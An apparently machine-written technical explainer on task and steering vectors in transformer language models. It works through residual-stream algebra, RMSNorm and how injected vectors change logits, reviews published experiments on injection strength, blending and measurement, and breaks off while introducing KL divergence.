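# How task vectors in transformer layers influence output logits

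## What is a task vector?

A task vector is a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, that represents a task inside a language model. Adding it to the model's internal state can make the model perform that task on a prompt with no instructions or examples. Researchers study task vectors mainly to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights (the numbers learned during training).

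The blog post *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs* gives a simple example using Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Given the prompt "France ->", the model outputs "Italy", a fair guess if the prompt is the start of a list of countries. Given "Egypt -> Cairo, Norway -> Oslo, Estonia ->", it outputs "Tallinn". The model's internal state at layer 14 was saved at the last token of this longer prompt. The model then ran "France ->" again with the saved state in place of its own at the same layer, and the output changed to "Paris". Since the longer prompt mentions neither France nor Paris, the saved state can hardly have contained the answer. It must have contained something closer to "give the capital", which the later layers then applied to France.

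That example uses one prompt and a layer the author chose after trying several. The systematic experiments appear below, after the terms needed to understand them.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last position matters most here because the model predicts the next token from it.

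Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, and each head brings information from the current and earlier positions to the current one. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state and leave the old content in place. For one token position, with $h^l$ for the hidden state after layer $l$, $a_k^l$ for the output of head $k$ and $m^l$ for the output of the MLP, the update is

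$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k^{l} + m^{l}.$$

Repeating this over all $L$ layers gives a final state that is one long sum:

$$h^{L} = h^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k^{l} + m^{l}\Big),$$

where $h^0$ is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. This is why injection, the addition of a vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, can work at all. The injected vector remains a term in the sum right up to the end, and it also changes what the later heads and MLPs read, and therefore what they write.

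Two properties of a vector will matter throughout. Its norm is its length, $\|h\| = \sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}$, so the vector $(4, 3)$ has norm 5. Its direction is what remains after dividing by the norm, here $(0.8, 0.6)$. Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores both lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so even a value of 0.1 is far larger than random directions would produce.

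Before the model turns the last hidden state into a prediction, it rescales that state. Llama 2 and many other models do this with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an older step called LayerNorm. For a state with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2} = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

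The gains $g_j$ are weights that the model learns in training. If every coordinate of $h$ doubles, so does $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$, and the two factors cancel. The output is the same for a short state and a long one that point the same way. Geometrically, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves, every output lies on a single ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains. (LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation, so it removes the overall scale too.)

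The last step is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row with the normalized state gives that token's logit, its raw score, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the readout this way, with normalization included. Many descriptions omit it. Elhage and colleagues leave it out to keep the algebra simple. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) split the logits into one contribution per head and MLP, with no normalization in the formula, but note that normalization behaves like a linear map if the scaling factor is treated as a constant. This is harmless for a fixed prompt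 but less so for an injected vector, because the injection can change the factor. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) includes the factor in its formula, where all contributions to the logits share one scale that depends on their whole sum. A vector that makes the final state longer therefore also shrinks the contribution of everything else in that state.

### Three ways to obtain a task vector

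The idea goes back to two independent papers from 2023. One of them, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson), proposed that a transformer does in-context learning in two stages. The earlier layers compress the examples into a vector $\theta$ that represents a rule, and the later layers apply that rule to the query. The two stages are hard to tell apart in an ordinary run because the early layers already have access to the query and the late layers can still attend to the examples.

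Hendel and colleagues separate the stages in an experiment. The model first reads a few examples followed by a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and they save the hidden state at the final arrow after some layer $l$. The model then reads only "Corn →", and at layer $l$ the saved state replaces the arrow's hidden state. Because the first prompt ends in a dummy query, the saved state contains no information about corn, and because the second prompt has no examples, the later layers have none to attend to. They ran this on 18 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms and capitals, with open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the saved state, accuracy was 10–20%.

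Replacing a state amounts to adding a difference, and this is how Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, write the first kind of task vector:

$$\theta = h_{\mathrm{ICL}}^{l} - h^{l}.$$

Here $h_{\mathrm{ICL}}^{l}$ is the last-token state from the prompt with examples and $h^{l}$ the last-token state from a zero-shot prompt, meaning one that contains the query and no worked examples. Adding $\theta$ to $h^l$ gives back exactly $h_{\mathrm{ICL}}^{l}$. (One wrinkle: the saved state can stay the same for every query, but $h^l$ changes with the query, and so the difference does too.)

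Hendel and colleagues tested whether the vector still determines the output when the prompt also contains examples, which high accuracy alone doesn't show. They injected the vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. With examples of taking the last item of a list and a vector for taking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. They also extracted 50 vectors per task, using different examples and dummy queries, and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. These results are decent evidence that the saved state represents the task rather than the particular examples, though only for tasks with one-token answers.

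In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first added the average last-token state from antonym prompts to layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On zero-shot prompts, this produced antonyms with 24.3% accuracy. The average state contains much more than task information, so they looked for the attention heads that supply that information.

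Their search runs as follows. For each head, they average its output over many good prompts for a task. Then they give the model a spoiled prompt, in which shuffled answers no longer match their questions, and replace the output of that single head with its average from the good prompts. If the probability of the correct answer goes up, the head carries information about the task. Averaging this rise over prompts and tasks gives a ranking of all the heads, and the top ones form a set $\mathcal{A}$: 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs,

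$$v_t = \sum_{(l,k)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{k}^{l}(t).$$

Adding this vector about a third of the way up the network raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the plain average state raised it to only 9.5%. Adding the task vector to Llama 2 70B raised its accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

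These figures can't be used to rank the two methods, because the models, tasks and operations differ. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, point out that replacement can erase what earlier layers computed at that position, whereas addition adds to it. In their tests, neither kind of vector was available for every task. For finding the negating word in a sentence, injection reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, a more recent small model. For finding which part of the sentence the negation applies to, it reached between 0 and 50%, again on examples that the models could solve with ten demonstrations.

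The third way skips extraction. Yang and colleagues start from an arbitrary vector, add it to the hidden states of zero-shot prompts, and adjust it by gradient descent until the model gives the correct answers as often as possible. In symbols, for queries $x$ with correct answers $y$, they minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

over $\theta$ alone, with the model frozen. In the simplest version $\theta$ enters at one layer and at the last token, and training adjusts just $d$ numbers. The resulting learned task vectors were more accurate in their tests than both extracted kinds, at every layer.

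Hendel's and Todd's vectors consist of states and outputs that the model produced while reading examples, so their success is evidence about how in-context learning works. Gradient descent can find a vector that no prompt would ever produce, so a learned task vector is instead evidence about what the later layers can do with an injected vector. This is relevant to how such vectors change the logits, but findings about learned vectors may not hold for extracted ones. Current work still separates the two approaches. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026), for instance, distinguishes extracted task vectors from trained interventions, then proposes a trained method that adds two vectors to the input embeddings.

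In all these cases the vector replaces the examples. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) argues that a good task vector should therefore reproduce the probabilities the model would give with the examples in its prompt, as well as get the top answer right.

Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name "task vector" from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), where it means the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the original model. The task vectors discussed here are hidden-state vectors instead.

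### Direction, norm or both

An injected vector can change the direction of the final hidden state, its length, or both. A toy model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, all gains are 1, and the unembedding rows are $(1, 0)$ for "Italy" and $(0, 1)$ for "Paris". Without injection, the final state is $(4, 3)$. RMSNorm rescales it to $(1.13, 0.85)$, so "Italy" has the higher logit.

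If the injection adds $(4, 3)$ to the final state, the state becomes $(8, 6)$, which is twice as long and points the same way. After RMSNorm, the logits are again 1.13 and 0.85, so the answer doesn't change. Without the normalization, the gap between the logits would have doubled, and the model would have given "Italy" a higher probability. If the injection instead adds $(-3, 4)$, which has the same norm but is at right angles to the state, the state becomes $(1, 7)$. It has turned by 45 degrees, the logits are 0.2 and 1.4, and "Paris" now has the higher logit.

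Yang and colleagues conclude that the later layers rotate a task vector injected early toward the directions of the answer tokens, but mostly stretch one injected late. The final normalization discards length, so only direction seems to matter, which raises the question of how stretching can help.

A longer task vector can turn the hidden state further. In the toy example, doubling the added vector from $(-3, 4)$ to $(-6, 8)$ gives a final state of $(-2, 11)$, which has turned by 63 degrees instead of 45, and the lead of "Paris" over "Italy" grows from 1.2 to 1.64. The norm of the hidden state itself may also matter before the last layer, because a long state turns less than a short one when a later layer adds the same output to it.

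## How does adding a vector change the probabilities of the answer tokens?

The exact effect of adding a vector is easiest to work out when we add it to the last hidden state, just before the final normalization, because only the normalization, the unembedding and the softmax come after it.

Write $h$ for the last hidden state, $t$ for the task vector and $a$ for its strength, the number that multiplies it, so that the new state is $h + a\,t$. Let $r = \|h\|$ and $r' = \|h + a\,t\|$ be the norms before and after, $g$ the gains of RMSNorm, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the unembedding rows of two answer tokens. The softmax divides every $e^{z_v}$ by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

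$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = z_1 - z_2 = D.$$

This is the logit difference. At $D = 0$ the two tokens are equally likely, and at $D = 1$ the first is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the second. Before the injection,

$$D(0) = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,(u_1 - u_2)\cdot(g * h)}{r},$$

where $*$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Putting $h + a\,t$ in place of $h$ and $r'$ in place of $r$, and then splitting the sum, gives

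$$D(a) = \frac{r}{r'}\,D(0) + \frac{a\sqrt{d}\,(u_1 - u_2)\cdot(g * t)}{r'}.$$

The term on the left is the old logit difference, rescaled by the change in the state's norm. The term on the right is what the task vector contributes itself. A vector that favours neither answer makes the right-hand term zero, but it can still change $D$ through $r'$. (For LayerNorm the same formula holds once the average of the coordinates has been subtracted from both $h$ and $t$, apart from a constant that comes from LayerNorm's bias.)

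Setting $t = h$ and $a = c - 1$ scales the whole state by a factor $c$. RMSNorm cancels this scaling, so the two terms, $D(0)/c$ and $(c-1)\,D(0)/c$, add up to $D(0)$.

The formula also shows that the effect levels off. When $a$ is large, $r'$ grows almost in proportion to it, the old logit difference fades away, and

$$D(a) \;\to\; \frac{\sqrt{d}\,(u_1 - u_2)\cdot(g * t)}{\|t\|}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on $h$ or $a$. The logit difference $D(a)$ doesn't have to rise steadily toward it. The derivative of $D(a)$ has the same sign as an expression linear in $a$, so $D(a)$ can change direction once, and it can rise above the limit before falling back toward it.

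### Three parts of a vector

One logit difference doesn't describe the whole output, because tokens outside the task compete with the answers. With two answer tokens, a second number covers that competition:

$$A = \log\frac{p_1 + p_2}{1 - p_1 - p_2}.$$

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the log-odds of one answer against its opposite "preference" and the log-odds of both answers together against everything else "utility". When each answer is a single token, preference is $D$ and utility is $A$.

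A vector can act on $D$ and $A$ through three parts:

- The shared part raises all answer tokens together relative to the rest of the vocabulary.
- The selective part raises one answer relative to another.
- The unread part is at right angles to every unembedding row (after multiplying the rows by the gains), so it contributes to no logit at all.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32,000 unembedding rows but only 4,096 dimensions, so there may be no direction exactly orthogonal to every row. In practice, an "unread" direction is one whose dot products with the rows are very small. A vector that raised every logit equally would be just as useless for choosing a token, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

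A small example shows the parts at work. Take four coordinates, gains of 1, and a vocabulary of three tokens with the rows

- "positive": $(1, 1, 0, 0)$
- "negative": $(1, -1, 0, 0)$
- "other": $(0, 0, 1, 0)$

The first coordinate raises the logits of both answers, the second raises one answer's logit and lowers the other's, and the third raises the competing token's logit. The fourth has zero weight in every row of the unembedding matrix. The original state is $(0, 1, 2, 2)$, with norm 3. RMSNorm multiplies it by $\sqrt{4}/3$, which gives logits of 0.67 and −0.67 for the two answers and 1.33 for the competing token.

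| State | Norm | "positive" | "negative" | "other" | $D$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (0, 1, 2, 2) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 1.33 | −0.43 |
| Whole state doubled: (0, 2, 4, 4) | 6 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 1.33 | −0.43 |
| After adding (4, 0, 0, 0): (4, 1, 2, 2) | 5 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| After also adding (0, 4, 0, 0): (4, 5, 2, 2) | 7 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.86 | 2.06 |
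| Only the fourth coordinate longer: (0, 1, 2, 5.57) | 6 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Adding $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ lowers the competing token's probability from 0.61 to 0.17 and makes "positive" the most likely output, as one would hope for in a task vector. But it also reduces the logit difference between "positive" and "negative". The vector has the same product with both answer rows, so the right-hand term of the formula is zero, and the old difference shrinks from 1.33 to $\tfrac{3}{5}\times 1.33 = 0.80$. The probability of "negative" therefore rises by a larger factor than that of "positive".

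A purely shared vector cannot change which answer is more likely, since $r/r'$ is positive. It can still greatly improve accuracy if most mistakes on zero-shot prompts are tokens that aren't answers. To switch the model from one answer to the other, the vector needs a selective part, such as the $(0, 4, 0, 0)$ in the fourth row of the table.

In the last row, lengthening the unread coordinate doubles the norm, which halves every logit. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 2 and makes the distribution flatter. Both answers gain probability even though the change had nothing to do with either of them, so a rise in an answer's probability is weak evidence that a vector carries information about the task. The order of the tokens doesn't change, so a test that checks only the top token would find no effect.

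An unread part of the added vector flattens the probabilities only if it increases the state's norm. It can also cancel something already in the state. For example, adding $(0, 0, 0, -2)$ to the original state shortens it and raises the probability of "other" to 0.68. Some neurons in real models seem to adjust the model's confidence through the final normalization in this way.

The example also shows how saturation can undo a useful effect. With $(8, 0, 0, 0)$ in place of $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, the probability of "positive" falls slightly from 0.57 to 0.55, while that of "negative" rises to 0.34. As the strength grows without bound, both probabilities approach 0.47. In that limit, the shared part has raised both answers over the competing token as far as it can, and the original state's information about which answer was right is lost. If the shared and selective parts grow together, in the direction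 $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, the logit difference is 2.86 at strength 4, peaks at 2.91 at strength 8 and then declines toward 2.83.

### Whose norm?

Doubling the whole final state leaves the output alone, but a longer task vector turns that state further, as the two-coordinate example with "Italy" and "Paris" showed. In general, if $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $t$, the injection turns the state by an angle $\varphi$ with

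$$\tan\varphi = \frac{a\|t\|\sin\theta}{r + a\|t\|\cos\theta}.$$

When the two vectors are at right angles, the tangent of the angle by which the state turns is $a\|t\|/r$, so the angle depends on both lengths. In the four-dimensional example, adding $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ turns the state by 53 degrees, but it would turn a state twice as long by only 34 degrees.

A claim that a task vector works "through norm" or "through direction" is incomplete unless it specifies which vector's norm or direction is meant. A later layer that stretches only the task vector's part of the residual stream changes the direction of the hidden state and therefore the logits. Stretching the entire hidden state by one factor has no such effect at the final normalization, which removes that factor. Adding length in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores also changes the hidden state's direction, but only flattens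 the output probabilities.

### Small strengths: a nearly straight line

The formula makes a prediction that experiments can check. For small $a$, it is approximately

$$D(a) \approx D(0) + a\left[\frac{\sqrt{d}\,(u_1-u_2)\cdot(g*t)}{r} - D(0)\,\frac{h\cdot t}{r^2}\right],$$

so the logit difference should change in proportion to the strength, and the probability of an answer should follow an S-shaped curve. The straight line holds while $a\|t\|$ is small compared with $r$. For a vector at right angles to the state, $D$ falls short of the line by 11% when the added vector is half as long as the state, and by 29% when it is equally long.

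The experiments mostly use steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a general aspect of a model's behaviour, such as its tone or the character it plays. Researchers often compute a steering vector by averaging the hidden states over prompts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Adding a steering vector involves the same algebra as adding a task vector.

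Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the linear law together with the effect of examples in the prompt. Their main data are sets of 1,000 questions that ask whether a statement is something the model would say, with Yes or No as the answer. Each set belongs to one persona, among them psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The prompt contained between 0 and 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona, and the team added a steering vector for the same persona at one layer. With $N$ for the number of examples, they modelled the log-odds of the fitting answer as

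$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,a + b + \gamma N^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $k$ is the effect of one unit of vector strength, $b$ is the model's starting inclination, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe how evidence from examples accumulates with diminishing returns. The effects of the vector and the examples add in log-odds, so the model needs fewer examples to adopt the persona when the vector's strength is positive and more when it is negative.

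They fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, using 725 averages, each over 100 random prompts, and then predicted the results for strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over five personas, was 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. The equation also predicted how many examples it takes before the persona's answer becomes the more likely one, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 on the three smaller models.

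The result also holds outside the original personas, though the correlation was somewhat weaker, at 0.87, for traits that the models already lean toward, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 for a sentiment task in which the meanings of the three labels had been switched around. The vector in the sentiment task is the closest to a task vector in the strict sense, because it represents a new mapping from inputs to labels.

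These correlations slightly overstate how well the law fits. They compare probabilities, and at the flat ends of an S-curve a large error in log-odds barely changes the probability. Of the strengths tested, 21 are spaced 0.1 apart between −1 and 1, so predicting left-out values there mostly means filling small gaps. Averaging over 100 prompts also smooths out differences between individual prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that the equation fits averages better than raw data.

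However, the effect can't come from a vector that merely favours the token "Yes", because the fitting answer is Yes for half of the questions and No for the other half, so such a vector would lose on one half what it gained on the other. The steering vector enters Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 of 32, and the later layers have to combine the persona with the particular statement before either token becomes more likely. The formula for the last hidden state doesn't imply that the effect stays linear across those layers. The observed linearity therefore also shows that the later layers pass on a modest change in their input roughly in proportion to its size.

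Bigelow and colleagues found that the proportionality holds only within a limited range of vector strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the S-curve held for strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two kinds of moral nihilism. With much stronger vectors, the probability of the fitting answer drifted to 0.5, even with very long prompts full of examples. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength. In the models that did respond, usually only one or a few layers gave a strong effect.

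In a follow-up, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked at eleven possible answers rather than two or three. They had a model rate a story for happiness, fear and other emotions after each sentence, on a scale from 0 to 10, and averaged the eleven numbers weighted by their probabilities. Adding a vector for happiness shifted these ratings through the course of the story. To raise this average, the selective part of a vector has to raise the probabilities of a range of high numbers relative to low ones.

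### Where the line bends

Xu and colleagues show the bend more directly because they plotted log-odds instead of probabilities. They tested Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 14 on questions about psychopathy, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Each question had two opposite answers. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, went through a transition and then flattened. Utility was highest near strength zero, fell as the strength grew in either direction, and then levelled off. Small trained changes to the weights produced curves shaped much like those from steering vectors.

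Utility fell in these experiments, whereas $A$ rose with each added vector in the four-dimensional example, probably because the starting points differ. The models in the experiments were instruction-tuned and could already answer the ordinary questions they received in a valid form, so a vector could improve little and disrupt a lot. With a zero-shot prompt like "France ->", most of the probability initially lies on tokens that aren't capitals, so a task vector with a shared part can greatly increase the probability of the answer tokens.

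To explain the bend, Xu and colleagues hypothesize that hidden states ordinarily stay close to a low-dimensional surface, and that the later layers can reliably process only states near it. Under this hypothesis, adding a vector of modest size moves the state toward the concept, but adding a larger one moves it off the surface, so preference stops rising and utility drops.

The normalization explains at least part of this more simply. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses steering with and without it, which makes it possible to see what the normalization contributes.

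Their simplified model computes the logits as $z = W_U h$ with nothing in between, and they assume that training has made its probabilities match the data exactly. The steering vector is the average state over contexts that belong to a concept minus the average over contexts that don't. For each token $v$, let $M(v)$ be the average log-probability of the token in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Since the logits are linear in the state, adding the vector with strength $a$ multiplies each token's probability by $e^{aM(v)}$, and dividing by the new total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

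$$p_a(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{a M(v)}}{\sum_{u} p(u)\,e^{a M(u)}}.$$

For any two tokens, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is then exactly linear in $a$, with slope $M(v_1) - M(v_2)$. In this model the linear law never breaks. Single probabilities behave less simply, because

$$\frac{dp_a(v)}{da} = p_a(v)\left(M(v) - \bar{M}(a)\right),$$

where $\bar{M}(a)$ is the average of $M$ under the current probabilities. That average keeps rising, since its own derivative is the variance of $M$. A token therefore gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average and loses it again once the average has overtaken it. Most tokens trace out a bump. Only those with the largest $M$ rise forever, and only those with the smallest fall throughout.

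Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, with $M$ equal to 2, 1 and 0. At strength 2 the probabilities are 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43. At strength 5 they are 0.94, 0.06 and 0.004. The second token's probability more than triples at strength 2 but falls below its starting value at strength 5, though only the vector's length has changed. If the second token is the correct answer to a query, and the first is a word associated with the task in general, the vector makes the correct answer more likely at strength 2 but will give a wrong answer at strength 5.

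Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and on twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. They built each vector from 500 generated texts with the concept and 500 without it, and added it at every position of the prompt. The bumps appeared across models and concepts, and a few tokens dominated at high strength. These included "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, and "algebra" and "geometric" for mathematics. Vectors injected in early layers more often promoted tokens that had little to do with the concept.

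The prediction for whole concepts was less accurate. In theory, the total probability of a concept's tokens rises in an S-curve. The test used another language model to judge whether the concept was present in 32 sampled texts for each of 12 prompts. The S-curve appeared more often than not, but some curves rose, dipped and rose again. Measurement error caused part of this. For Gemma 3 1B and the concept of evil, the judge had counted texts with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter instruction removed much of the early rise. In other cases the steered model started producing punctuation, which the theory doesn't cover.

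Another theorem shows that, near strength zero, the model's average cross-entropy loss on its training text grows with the square of the steering strength, so any steering makes the model slightly worse on average. The loss followed this U-shape on a million tokens of web text. Task vectors can still succeed because an ideally trained model is at its best on average text, and a zero-shot prompt for a specific task is a very unusual sample of that text.

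With the final normalization back in place, the logits of a full transformer are

$$z(a) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h + a\,t + R(a)\big),$$

where $t$ enters at an earlier layer and $R(a)$ collects everything the later layers do differently because of it. Attention and MLP blocks read a normalized state, so their outputs, and with them $R(a)$, stay within fixed bounds however strong the vector gets. The term $a\,t$ has no such bound. At high strength it dwarfs the rest, and the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(t)$. This is the same limit as in the formula for the last hidden state, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that it applies to injection at any layer. In their experiments, the loss stopped rising at high strengths and stayed on a plateau, as it should if the output no longer depends on the text.

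A task vector stops working in this limit. The vector for "give the capital" is useful because it leads to "Paris" for France and "Cairo" for Egypt, so the output must depend on the query. At very high strength, every country would get the same answer. Task vectors are therefore useful only at moderate strength, where $R(a)$, the reaction of the later layers, isn't negligible and the theorem is of little help.

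The limit may also explain why Bigelow and colleagues saw their models drift to 0.5. If the output is the same for every question, and Yes is the fitting answer to half of them, the average probability of the fitting answer must be one half, whichever token the vector makes more likely. They attribute the drift to a breakdown of the linear representation of concepts, and the state that Xu and colleagues imagine, far off the usual surface, might also cause it. But normalization alone is enough to cause the drift, and it gives a more precise prediction because it specifies the distribution the model ends up with. It can't explain exactly where the straight line starts to bend, because that depends on how the later layers respond.

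The effect of adding a vector $t$ with strength $a$ should stop being linear in $a$ when $a\|t\|$ becomes comparable to the norm of the hidden state. Both norms depend on the model, the layer and how the vector was made, which explains why the strengths used differ so much between studies. A strength of 3 is already high in one experiment, while another goes up to 200.

### Mixing two task vectors

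If task vectors add up, a blend of two might make a model do both tasks at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* after noticing that mixed prompts have this effect. In one such prompt, they gave Llama-3 70B twenty examples each of four kinds of addition, with the sum written in digits, English, French or Spanish, and then the query "91 + 83". The model gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52, 22, 13 and 11%.

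They then extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B with the method of Hendel and colleagues, in which a saved hidden state replaces the model's own. In a two-dimensional projection, the vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the single tasks, roughly where the proportions of the examples would put them. So the team made such blends artificially,

$$t_\lambda = \lambda\,t_1 + (1-\lambda)\,t_2,$$

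and inserted them into zero-shot prompts, with 100 queries for each value of $\lambda$. One pair of tasks was to copy either the first or the second of two given items. The other was to translate a number into German or Italian. As $\lambda$ increased, probability moved from one task's answer to the other's, and for intermediate values both answers had a share.

However, the blended vector only partly reproduced the results of a mixed prompt. The probabilities changed less linearly with $\lambda$ than with each task's share of the examples in a prompt, and more probability went to tokens that were correct for neither task. In the translation case, these tokens together received a large share of the probability, though the two correct answers usually remained the top two. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending vectors is sufficient to produce the effect but doesn't fully explain what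 the model does with mixed examples.

The algebra of the softmax accounts for both departures, at least in outline. Blending states averages logits, and an average of logits is not an average of probabilities. Suppose that the state for one task gives logits of 8 and 0 to the two answers, the state for the other task gives 0 and 8, and an irrelevant token has a logit of 4 in both. With either state alone, the right answer has a probability of 0.98 and the irrelevant token 0.02. Halfway between them all three logits are 4, and the irrelevant token has a third of the probability. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the logits are 2, 6 and 4, so a task with a quarter of the weight gets less than 2% of the probability instead of 25%. (The normalization then multiplies all three logits by a common factor, which leaves the even split as it is and makes the uneven one more extreme.)

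This calculation is exact only for states blended after the last layer, but Xiong and colleagues inserted their blended vectors earlier. A model given mixed examples can do better than averaging the logits, because its layers can compute an answer for each task separately and then weight the answers. With blended vectors, the later layers start from a single state in which the tasks are already combined.

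## How is a task vector's effect on the output measured?

To measure what a task vector does, researchers run the same queries with and without it and compare the outputs. They need two baselines: a zero-shot prompt without the vector, and a few-shot prompt, which contains worked examples. For any measure of performance $m$, the share of the examples' benefit that the vector recovers is

$$\frac{m_{\text{vector}} - m_{\text{zero-shot}}}{m_{\text{few-shot}} - m_{\text{zero-shot}}}.$$

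The same fraction can be calculated for patching, in which a saved state replaces the model's own. On eight text-classification tasks, Kwon and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B on zero-shot prompts and 82.7% with 30 examples in the prompt. Hendel's saved states reached 70.8%, recovering 38% of the gain from the examples, and Todd's function vectors reached 66.8%, recovering 17%.

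### Accuracy, probability and logit difference

The fraction can differ greatly depending on $m$. If "positive" is the right answer in the four-dimensional example, adding $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ improved accuracy by making "positive" the top token and also raised its probability, but it reduced the logit difference between "positive" and "negative".

Accuracy changes only when the top token changes, so it misses any effect that stops short of that point. It also depends on which tokens may compete. Kwon and colleagues compare only the task's labels with each other, so the model's answer is the most probable label even if some unrelated token is more probable still. Under this rule, the shared part of a vector, which raises all answer tokens together, can't improve accuracy at all. That may be one reason why Todd's function vectors gained only three points here, after lifting GPT-J from 5.5% to 57.5%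 in a test where any token could win. (The tasks and models differ too.)

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, scored a different kind of "function vector", the average last-token state on few-shot prompts minus the average on zero-shot prompts. For most tasks, an output counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, and the reported accuracy is the best over all layers and strengths. Choosing the best setting this way inflates the result somewhat, since each task has only 60 to 95 word pairs. The text match is also lenient for single-letter answers, because the letter can appear inside an unrelated word.

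Probability can show changes too small to affect accuracy, but it flattens out near 0 and 1. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 increases the probability of the first from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising the difference from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. The average change in probability over many queries therefore mostly reflects those where neither answer was already close to certain.

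The logit difference has no such ceiling, but it ignores every other token, so it can improve while both answers remain far too improbable for the model to produce either. Reporting it together with $A$, the log-odds of all answer tokens against the rest of the vocabulary, shows when this happens.

### Matching the few-shot distribution

Kwon and colleagues turn their criterion, that a task vector should reproduce the few-shot probabilities, into a number. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over queries $x$:

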